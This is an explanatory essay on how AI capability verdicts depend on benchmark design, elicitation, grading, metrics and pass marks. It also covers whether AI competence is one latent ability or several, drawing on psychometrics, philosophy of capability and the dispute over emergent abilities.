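# How capability verdicts about AI depend on the test, and whether AI competence should be divided into separate abilities

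## What a capability verdict is and how a test produces one

A capability verdict is a claim, based on test results, that an AI system can or cannot do something, or can do it at a stated level. Examples are "this model can reason" and "this model is below the danger level for cyberattacks". Developers use such verdicts to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards. Employers, researchers and governments use them to judge how far the technology has advanced. Most verdicts are based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items (single questions or tasks) and a rule for scoring the answers. Psychologists have used similar tests for over a century and recognized the central difficulty early. A score records how someone did on particular items on a particular day, but the people who read it nearly always want to know about something broader.

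### One system, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in the autumn of 2026. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI runs. In November, a comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), in which the rival company Anthropic announced its own new models, put Astra at about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of paid freelance projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the scores on that index as 20.8% for Astra, 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for its Fable 5.2.

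The mathematics score supports a strong but narrow claim. At its best setting, Astra solves nearly every problem in a set that mathematicians wrote to be very hard; OpenAI's older GPT-5 Pro had solved six of the 48 problems in the tier's first version. The score does not by itself show that Astra can do a mathematician's job, much of which is finding questions worth asking and making them precise. Other evidence bears on whether it can, such as OpenAI's report that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240.

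Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare the system's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. Astra's score means that they judged its work acceptable on about 50 of the 240 projects. Astra can therefore do some freelance work, but the score does not show that it could do a fifth of remote jobs. Hinchcliffe makes the same point about Fable 5.2, arguing that the index samples a restricted set of tasks under particular conditions and leaves out most of what employment involves.

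The two numbers are compatible as results on two different sets of tasks, though they would be hard to reconcile as measurements of a single quantity, "how capable Astra is". A FrontierMath problem has one final answer that a program can check, whereas a freelance project produces a folder of files. One client, for instance, wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different stone, along with photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold. A system can be excellent at long derivations and still model the ring's prongs too poorly for a jeweller to sell it.

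### From items to verdict

Getting from a test's tasks to a capability verdict takes several steps, and at each one somebody makes a choice that could have been different.

The first step in building a test is choosing its items, which determines what the verdict is about. Scale AI, the data company that built the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance projects because they are self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. The median project takes a professional around 11.5 hours and pays $200. This choice leaves out work that depends on colleagues or on years in the same job. The selection also matters among items of the same kind. ExploitBench measures whether a system can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the models' exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected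 the results, so it built a second set from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer items may be harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. But the second result contradicts the conclusion, which a reader might have drawn from the first, that Astra could exploit any known vulnerability.

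The next step is elicitation, which covers everything the testers do to get a system's best performance, such as choosing prompts, tools, retries and thinking time. Much of it is built into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The budget was $50 a project, except for the expensive Fable 5, which got $150. Other testers make different choices. OpenAI publishes the highest score a model reached at any effort setting. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's table for FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a software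 change is good enough to merge, lists Fable 5.2 at the "Xhigh" setting and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium". Higher effort doesn't always improve performance. Fable 5.2 scored lower at "Max", where it cost $44.70 a task, than at "Xhigh".

Each piece of work is then graded. On the Remote Labor Index, a human evaluator judges whether the deliverable satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that, in Scale AI's words, "it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The Center for AI Safety tried to replace these evaluators with an AI judge, which it tuned until it matched the human acceptance rate on four earlier systems. On GPT-5.5, which was not one of those four, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects where humans accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it would be useful for comparing models but badly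 misleading as a measure of how much work a model can do. Part of the problem is that grading well requires the skills being tested. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model, and a judge can detect that only by opening the project file.

Testers must also decide how to grade refusals. Fable 5 declined some test questions on safety grounds. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, it stayed at or near the top of the rankings where another Claude model answered in its place, but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. The right rule depends on how the result will be used. A buyer gets no answer whether the model refuses or fails, but someone worried about danger wants to know what the model could do if it stopped refusing.

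The metric then condenses the marks into a number. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index give each project a 1 (fails the standard), 2 (meets it) or 3 (exceeds it). The automation rate is the share of projects with a 2 or a 3, so a project that narrowly fails counts the same as one with no work submitted. A different metric can reverse a ranking. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, uses two metrics. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 narrowly beats Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons, by 1,800 points to 1,785, but Fable 5.2 meets the task's written requirements more often.

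Aggregation combines results across items, and often across whole benchmarks. The automation rate weights every project equally regardless of price, and this choice can affect the result. The 240 projects are worth $140,000 in total, an average of about $580 each, which is nearly three times the median, so a few expensive projects hold much of the value. A rate weighted by price would depend heavily on those few. Composite indices raise the same issue on a larger scale. In the table in OpenAI's announcement, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 57.9% to 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and by 41.4% to 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which merges a number of tests into one figure, they score 61.2 and 60.9, so someone who followed only the index would have seen almost no difference between them.

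A pass mark is the score at which a verdict changes from "cannot" to "can". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested several models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and research planning. The leading models, Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then held six models to the standard Epoch sets for an employee, and none met it. Results like these may be fairly described as either "does two thirds of the work" or "cannot do the job". Some pass marks also have consequences. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and at launch the public version refused advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits.

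The last step is to put the result into words. "Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 at its best effort setting" becomes "Astra saturates FrontierMath", which may become "AI has mastered mathematics" in a headline. Each version claims more than the one before, with no new evidence. Most disputes about what a model can do are between people who accept the same score but disagree about what claim it supports.

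### Reliability, construct validity and latent ability

Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, has separate names for two ways in which a verdict can go wrong. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when the testers repeat it under the same conditions. In the classical model an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

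reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

A test score has several sources of error. The system may answer differently on a second run. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of 48 problems, but together they solved eight. Graders may also disagree, so the Remote Labor Index takes the majority vote of three evaluators, whose agreement Scale Labs puts at 94.4%. Scores also depend on which items were sampled. If the 240 projects are a random sample of such work, the standard error of Astra's rate is √(0.208 × 0.792 / 240), or 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 16% to 26%. Opus 5.5's half-point lead over Astra is a single project, so it doesn't support any verdict. Fable 5.2 leads by 49 projects, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

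On a small test, chance alone can produce a large difference in scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in its first version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. Epoch did not find this 30-point gap statistically significant.

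Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its users say it measures. The idea goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which dealt with attributes such as anxiety or intelligence, for which no single observable outcome can serve as the standard of correctness. They proposed testing an interpretation of the scores as one tests a theory. If the scores reflect the attribute, they should correlate with whatever the theory links to it and not with other things. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is wrong, and more work is needed to find out which. A highly reliable test can still lack construct validity, since it may consistently measure the wrong thing.

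Some researchers measure AI by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. This measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, so success rates should fall as projects get longer. When the Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with project length. The center allows that the assumption is accurate in specific domains such as coding. It fails on the index's mixture of work, so a time horizon calculated from the index would look precise but have very little basis.

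Both concepts presuppose something behind the scores. A latent ability is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from the pattern of successes and failures. It is one way of making precise the notion of competence, the underlying capacity that performance on a test is supposed to reveal. Item response theory links the two with a curve, which in its basic form is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

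Here P is the probability that a system succeeds on an item, θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how steeply P rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, P is 0.5. For a system with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5, the exponent is −1.5 and P is 0.82. If the difficulty rises to b = 3, P falls to 0.05.

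One ability can therefore produce a very high score on one test and a very low score on another. Freelance projects may just be harder for AI systems than Tier 4 problems, odd as that seems to humans. The scores so far are consistent with this. Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the revised Tier 4 and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, lower than Astra on both, as one would expect if Astra had more of the same ability.

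### Whether verdicts shift and whether competence divides

The first main question is whether capability verdicts change when the test changes and, if so, by how much and at which step. The second is whether the competence behind the scores is one quantity or is better described as a set of separate abilities.

The item response curve shows how a verdict's dependence on the test is related to the number of abilities involved. If there is a single ability, θ, and every item has positive discrimination, meaning that the chance of success rises with θ, then the abler of two systems has the better chance on every item and so the higher expected score on every test. Tests would still differ in difficulty and precision, and absolute scores would vary, but apart from chance and unequal test conditions, the same system would come out ahead on every test. With several abilities, this is no longer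 guaranteed. A score on a test that draws on more than one ability combines them, and the choice of items determines how much each one counts.

The figures in OpenAI's table show how the weight given to each test can change a ranking. Astra leads Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on the revised Tier 4, but trails it by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, with tools allowed. Astra leads by 77.4 to 76.4 when the two tests count equally, but Fable 5.1 leads by 72.6 to 70.7 when Humanity's Last Exam gets two thirds of the weight. The lead changes when that test's share passes about 56%, without any change in either system. One such reversal does not prove that there are two abilities, since different tools or settings could also produce it. To find out how many abilities there are, researchers need the scores of many systems on many tests,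 from which they can infer factors, the unobserved variables that make some scores rise and fall together.

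## Capability, competence and performance

Saying that an AI system "can" do a task goes beyond reporting its score, because it is also a claim about what the system would do on untested items and in untested conditions. "This model can add two-digit numbers" remains true while the model is idle, and one wrong sum does not make it false. A capability verdict is therefore a claim that the system has a lasting feature, and the score is only evidence for that claim. Philosophers disagree about what kind of feature this is, and their answers affect which results count as evidence for it.

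Anyone judging a system's capability also has to say what counts as the system. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, which together compute a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They treat the prompt, the sampling method and any content filters as background conditions of the test. They acknowledge that this is largely a convention, and that elaborate software around a model can amount to a new model. The agents tested on the Remote Labor Index had a desktop full of professional applications, and whether their work is credited to the model or to the whole combination depends on which one counts as the system.

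### Chomsky's distinction and fair comparisons

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics in 1965. Competence is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people know every rule needed to parse "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but they get lost because they run out of working memory. An English speaker who can't understand a sentence of Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge to do so.

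In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines and warns of two errors. One is inferring competence from success. BERT, a language model from 2018, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study that traced much of this success to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. That shortcut fails on "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer", which contain the same words, although neither follows from the other. When the researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

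The opposite error is to infer a lack of competence from failure. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor motor control, not because they know nothing of gravity. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows, which require only looking, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Accommodating a creature's limits can also confirm that it lacks a competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it less likely that the vocal tract was the main obstacle.

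Firestone draws three rules for "species-fair" comparison from research on image recognition:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, while people notice nothing. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes that still fooled them also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
- **Give humans machine limits.** Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". They have to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
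- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but only on patches that researchers had selected for humans. On patches selected for networks, their accuracy collapsed too.

One difference between people and networks remained under all three rules. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million examples. This is good evidence that those networks lacked a competence, but not that today's models lack it, since their architectures are different.

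### The conditional analysis

According to Harding and Sharadin, most practitioners implicitly hold that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. On this view, a model that fails under a bad prompt may still have the ability, because it could succeed under a different prompt. But a model can also meet this standard by coincidence. For example, if a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition.

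Their own analysis adds a condition from an old philosophical account of human abilities, on which people can do something if they would do it on trying. Somebody must first specify the queries, meaning the problems themselves (such as the pair 23 and 34), and what counts as success. Then:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the queries when it "tries" to do X.

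In the sense used here, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X and not at something else. This implies nothing about will or desire. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the tester changes something relevant to X and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. If a model is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "what is 23 + 34" with "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model instructed to say 57 fails the first half of this test, and one instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would fail the second. A model that never carried would answer 52 to 23 + 39 but pass both halves. It is trying to add, so its wrong answer is real evidence of inability.

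"Reliably" means across a suitable range of queries. Harding and Sharadin set no success rate because the right one depends on the capability. Even one success at producing something like hate speech may be a concern. To apply the analysis, a tester runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. If a model refuses 40 of 100 problems and solves 57 of the 60 it attempts, its raw score is 57%, but its success rate on attempts is 95%.

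Discarding outputs can make an incompetent system look competent. Its answers to hard problems may change whenever the wording changes. Under the behavioural test those answers aren't attempts, so the tester discards them, and the success rate on the remaining, easier problems looks excellent. Harding and Sharadin warn against ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. A tester who follows their protocol should therefore publish the number of discarded outputs along with the success rate. Harding and Sharadin also admit that the test doesn't work where any change to the input is relevant, as in translation, and that it can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. In such cases researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

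In this analysis, prompting methods play different roles as evidence. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt can get a model to try the intended task instead of another. Asking it to reason step by step mainly raises its chance of success once it is trying. Models respond differently to the same prompt, so a fair comparison tests each one under the conditions that suit it best.

Developers commonly fine-tune models, meaning they train an existing model further, using human ratings to discourage harmful output. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually changes how often a model tries to produce harmful material, not whether it succeeds when it tries, because the training alters the model little and users can often undo it or bypass it with a prompt. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses a similar distinction between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities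 (what it tends to do). A low rate of harmful answers is therefore evidence of a low propensity, but only weak evidence that the model has lost the capability.

Perfect safety training would be a problem for the analysis. If no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech, most people would say that it can't write any, yet "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. Philosophers know the same problem from human cases, such as a person who dances well unless they try to. Harding and Sharadin could borrow a standard repair, which requires that the model have some practically available action by which it would do X. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. The repair works, but it makes capability depend partly on propensity.

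### Anthropocentric bias

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that AI researchers question a model's successes more readily than its failures. It defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, rather than as knowledge, because "knowledge" may suggest a human mind.

The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that failure at a task always shows a lack of the competence the task is meant to measure. Failure can have other causes. The task may make an extra demand. This was the issue in a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model has to repeat a change, such as ABC to ABE, with new letters. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy, while defenders replied that the scrambled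 version required counting positions, which those models did badly without tools. A model may also have too little computation. One experimental model filled a gap in a sentence wrongly after a few internal steps and correctly after more. Finally, one process in a model may interfere with another. Small networks that had learned a general method for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) still made mistakes until training removed the answers they had memorised earlier.

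Such explanations are useful only if they can be wrong. If the conditions are idealised enough, any failure is compatible with competence. The claim about counting can be tested, because if it is right, a model with a counting tool should solve the scrambled puzzles. If the model still fails, the critics' explanation gains support, as the explanation of Nim's failure did once sign language removed the need for speech.

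Mechanistic chauvinism, the other bias, is denying that a model is competent on the grounds that it succeeds by a method humans don't use. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network that adds by a general but unfamiliar algorithm is competent at addition, whereas one that looks up stored sums is not, since it can't handle new ones. They consider the objection that human cognition is the only proper yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They reply that humans are a reasonable place to start, but that defining a competence by how humans implement it would rule machines out by definition, before any test. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the related bias of scoring machines against an inflated picture of what people can do "anthropofabulation".

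### Two ways to test for grammar

Language models offer an unusual chance to look for competence behind performance, because a researcher can measure what a model does with a sentence without asking it anything. A model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the sum of the logarithms gives the log probability of the sentence:

log P(s) = Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A researcher can test a model's grammar by taking two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and crediting the model if it gives the correct one the higher probability. Alternatively, the researcher can put both sentences in a prompt and ask the model which is better.

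Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct measurement of probabilities on six models from around the time of GPT-3. The tasks tested next-word prediction, plausibility (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and syntax, the last with 735 pairs of sentences. The models nearly always did better when measured by probabilities. The two measures also agreed less as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a prompted question doesn't show that a model lacks a rule of grammar. They suggest that if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, it lies in the probabilities the models assign to sentences. They also report the opposing view of the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour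 directly reflects its competence and that, unlike a person, it gains nothing from more time. Models that reason before answering have since weakened the point about time.

Later results do not support a simple ranking of the two methods. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion were more accurate when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones were more accurate when prompted. Most models were accurate by both methods, yet the two sets of answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A model's prompted answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues conclude that prompted knowledge of grammar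 is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities.

Prompted answers also mostly beat probabilities in a study of implied meaning, Cho's (2026) *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It tested whether models infer "not all" from "some" and make similar inferences for 60 pairs of words. The results of the two methods correlated weakly, and Cho doubts that either captures a stable competence. The probability test may have been unfair, because it compared "the movie is not excellent" with "the movie is excellent", and the extra word by itself tends to make a sentence less probable. Some tasks can't be tested with probabilities. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether "he" refers to John or Bill, where the probability of "he" is the same on both readings.

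Both methods can also go badly wrong. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of sentences, asking each question twice with the options swapped. Ten models chose the same position on more than 95% of pairs, whichever sentence was there, so their prompted scores had almost nothing to do with grammar. Probabilities worked well for subject–verb agreement, with 95.1% accuracy. But on the vocative, the form Ukrainian requires for addressing someone by name, accuracy was 15.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Most models systematically preferred the wrong form, while a model with extra training on Ukrainian reached 95.0% after a correction for sentence length. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty that a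 higher probability may mean only that a sentence is likelier, not that the model treats it as grammatical.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand outputs. If the other 999 were real attempts, then on the conditional analysis the model can't do the task. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It would eventually produce any correct answer, but nobody would call it capable. If the other 999 were refusals, the model may be fully capable, though a single success is weak evidence of that. Even a 0.1% success rate can matter for misuse, because a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one success. Where a program can check the answers, a system that reruns the model until an answer passes may be able to do what the model alone can't.

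Success that depends on a special prompt counts toward a model's capability, since the analysis requires only that some suitable conditions exist. It doesn't count if the prompt contains the answer, because copying is then the best explanation of the output. Success with a special prompt also doesn't show that ordinary users can get the same result. Harding and Sharadin separate what people can do with a model from what the model can do. They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment, and a perfect content filter would remove only the ability in that deployment.

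A fine-tuned model is strictly a different model from the original, but Harding and Sharadin accept its success as indirect evidence about the original if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard a capability is to elicit. Firestone goes further in discussing image networks that classified objects by texture until researchers trained them on pictures in which only shape was informative, and concludes that the networks could have used shape all along. But the researchers used a whole new training set, so the result is clearer evidence of what such networks can learn than of what the earlier ones could do.

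Success on a test may be perfectly reliable and still misleading if the system has memorised the answers. GPT-4, for instance, had largely memorised a public set of questions about cause and effect, so its score on them was weak evidence of causal reasoning. New questions would be a better test. Still, an art expert who has memorised every vase that will ever come up for auction can do the auctioneer's job. Harding and Sharadin therefore hold that a system relying on memorised answers has the ability in that setting but lacks the general ability.

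### Realism and operationalism

All these judgements assume that a test can be wrong about a capability. Realists accept this. They hold that whether a model can do X is one fact about the model, which many tests measure imperfectly. Operationalists hold that each test defines its own capability. The classic statement of this view is from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that length measured with a rod and length measured with light are strictly two different concepts. Perrier (2025) comes close to this view in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose.

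A model's scores change with the prompt while its parameters stay the same, and realists infer that what the model can do stays the same too. An operationalist can reply that fixed parameters give a model a different disposition for each prompt, and that nothing marks one of these as the capability. One answer is the conditional analysis, on which a capability requires success under some suitable conditions, so failure under a bad prompt doesn't count against it.

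Realists also argue that people use verdicts to predict behaviour on new tasks, which requires something that carries over from the test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes this argument for estimating a system's latent variables instead of relying on scores for particular tasks. Operationalists reply that prediction needs only a correlation. Insurers use a driver's age to predict accidents without thinking that age measures skill. Prediction does need only a correlation, but a correlation that nobody can explain is a poor guide once the tasks or the models change.

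A further premise is that something inside the model best explains its robust success. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that internal representations, and not only memorised look-up, drive some of what language models do. On Yetman's account, an internal state is a representation if it carries information about some feature, the model can use this information, using it makes the model's behaviour robust to small changes, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. This supports realism about fairly specific capabilities more strongly than realism about a broad one such as "reasoning", which may involve many unrelated mechanisms.

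Operationalists argue from the premise that "can the model do X?" has no answer until somebody specifies the problems and the standard of success. Harding and Sharadin accept this premise and build it into their analysis. But specifying the question doesn't determine its answer, just as deciding what height counts as "tall" doesn't change anyone's height.

The next premise is that reasonable tests of the same capability disagree, as the two tests of grammar do. But sometimes the disagreement exposes a fault in one of the tests. For example, ten of the models that Babarytskyi and colleagues tested chose answers by their position when prompted. A strict operationalist has no grounds for calling those models' prompted scores inaccurate measures of grammar, because on that view the scores define a separate capability.

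Finally, operationalists argue that researchers can observe a capability only through tests, so they can't say which test is right. Realists can reply that researchers don't need a perfect test, because they can check imperfect ones against each other and against new items, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed for psychology. Harding and Sharadin add that most capabilities have no benchmark, yet people still make sensible claims about them, so a benchmark can't be part of what having a capability means.

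Realism explains error better, and there would be little point in improving a test if its results couldn't be wrong. But realism doesn't guarantee that each familiar word refers to a single fact. In the study by Song and colleagues, the larger models were accurate by both methods, yet the answers from the two methods agreed only weakly. A realist can accept this by concluding that "knows grammar" covers at least two capacities, one for assigning probabilities to sentences and one for judging them when asked.

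## How the metric and the pass mark change the verdict

Even when the system, the questions and the answers stay the same, the verdict can change if testers choose a different metric or pass mark. An all-or-nothing metric can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. A stricter pass mark can cut a headline figure to a fifth or a tenth, and it sometimes changes which of two systems ranks higher.

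### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Suppose that every answer in a test has k parts, such as the digits of a long sum, and that a system gets each part right with probability s, regardless of how it does on the others. If testers give credit for each part, the average score is s. If they use exact match, which gives credit only when every part is right, the average score is

s × s × … × s = sᵏ

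On a task with ten parts, a system that gets 80% of the parts right has an exact-match score of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If it improves to 99%, the score rises to about 0.90.

| Share of parts right (s) | Exact match, 3 parts | Exact match, 10 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A system whose accuracy on each part rises from 50% to 80% has eliminated more than half of its mistakes, yet its score on ten-part tasks is still only about 11%. If s is the accuracy on each part and k is the number of parts, the slope of the score curve is k·sᵏ⁻¹. For ten parts, the slope is 0.02 at s = 0.5 and 9.1 at s = 0.99, so the same small improvement in s raises the score over 400 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5.

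The formula depends on mistakes being independent. If a system that gets one part wrong usually gets the others wrong too, its exact-match score will be higher than sᵏ. If it always gets either every part of a question right or every part wrong, exact match equals s and the distortion disappears.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculate how this affects the size of system needed to pass. Suppose the error rate on each part falls as a power of scale, so that 1 − s = a/λᶜ, where λ is the scale and a and c are constants. For a high pass mark, requiring k correct parts instead of one multiplies the necessary scale by about k^(1/c). If quadrupling the scale halves the errors (c = 0.5), a ten-part answer needs a system about 100 times as large as a one-part answer does. Alpay and Alakkad also gave a panel of recent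 language models a task with several fields to fill in. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. They conclude that a jump in a thresholded score is compatible with gradual underlying change, not that every jump on a benchmark is an artefact.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of operations used in training). The score jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations,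 when the model had 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped similarly at 10²³ operations.

Results on the Word in Context test are a good warning against saying too early that models "cannot" do something. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance by being much larger, without the architectural changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

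Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric caused the jumps. For six of the tasks, they measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. The loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has only one part, and because they couldn't predict from the loss at what scale accuracy would rise sharply.

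Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are emergent abilities of Large Language Models a mirage?* (2023) that the metric explained much more than this. They took arithmetic problems on which the GPT-3 family seemed to make a leap, and found that progress was smooth when they replaced exact match with the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right. They also used more test questions and found that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero. Small tests can easily miss such low success rates, since a system with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

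Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The second gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. This metric helps to answer the objection about classification, because it shows that a one-part answer can also have a threshold. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 45% to 55% on a two-option question, its score goes from 0 to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's probabilities directly, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing harsh enough metrics.

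A later benchmark shows how compounding mistakes might produce a jump. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, tested 20 models on questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs that take five to seven steps. Models trained with fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored almost nothing, and scores rose sharply above that level. Son and colleagues then fitted a line to the weaker models' accuracy at each step and used it to predict the accuracy of the five best models. The prediction worked at every step but the last, even though the last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division. They suspect that mistakes accumulate, and the zodiac scores are at least consistent with this. EXAONE3.5-32B scored 2% and o1 scored 56%. If the seven steps were independent and equally hard, EXAONE3.5-32B would need to get 57% of steps right and o1 92%, a big difference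 but hardly evidence of a new ability. Son and colleagues expect that splitting the questions into finer steps would remove the jump entirely, but they haven't tested this.

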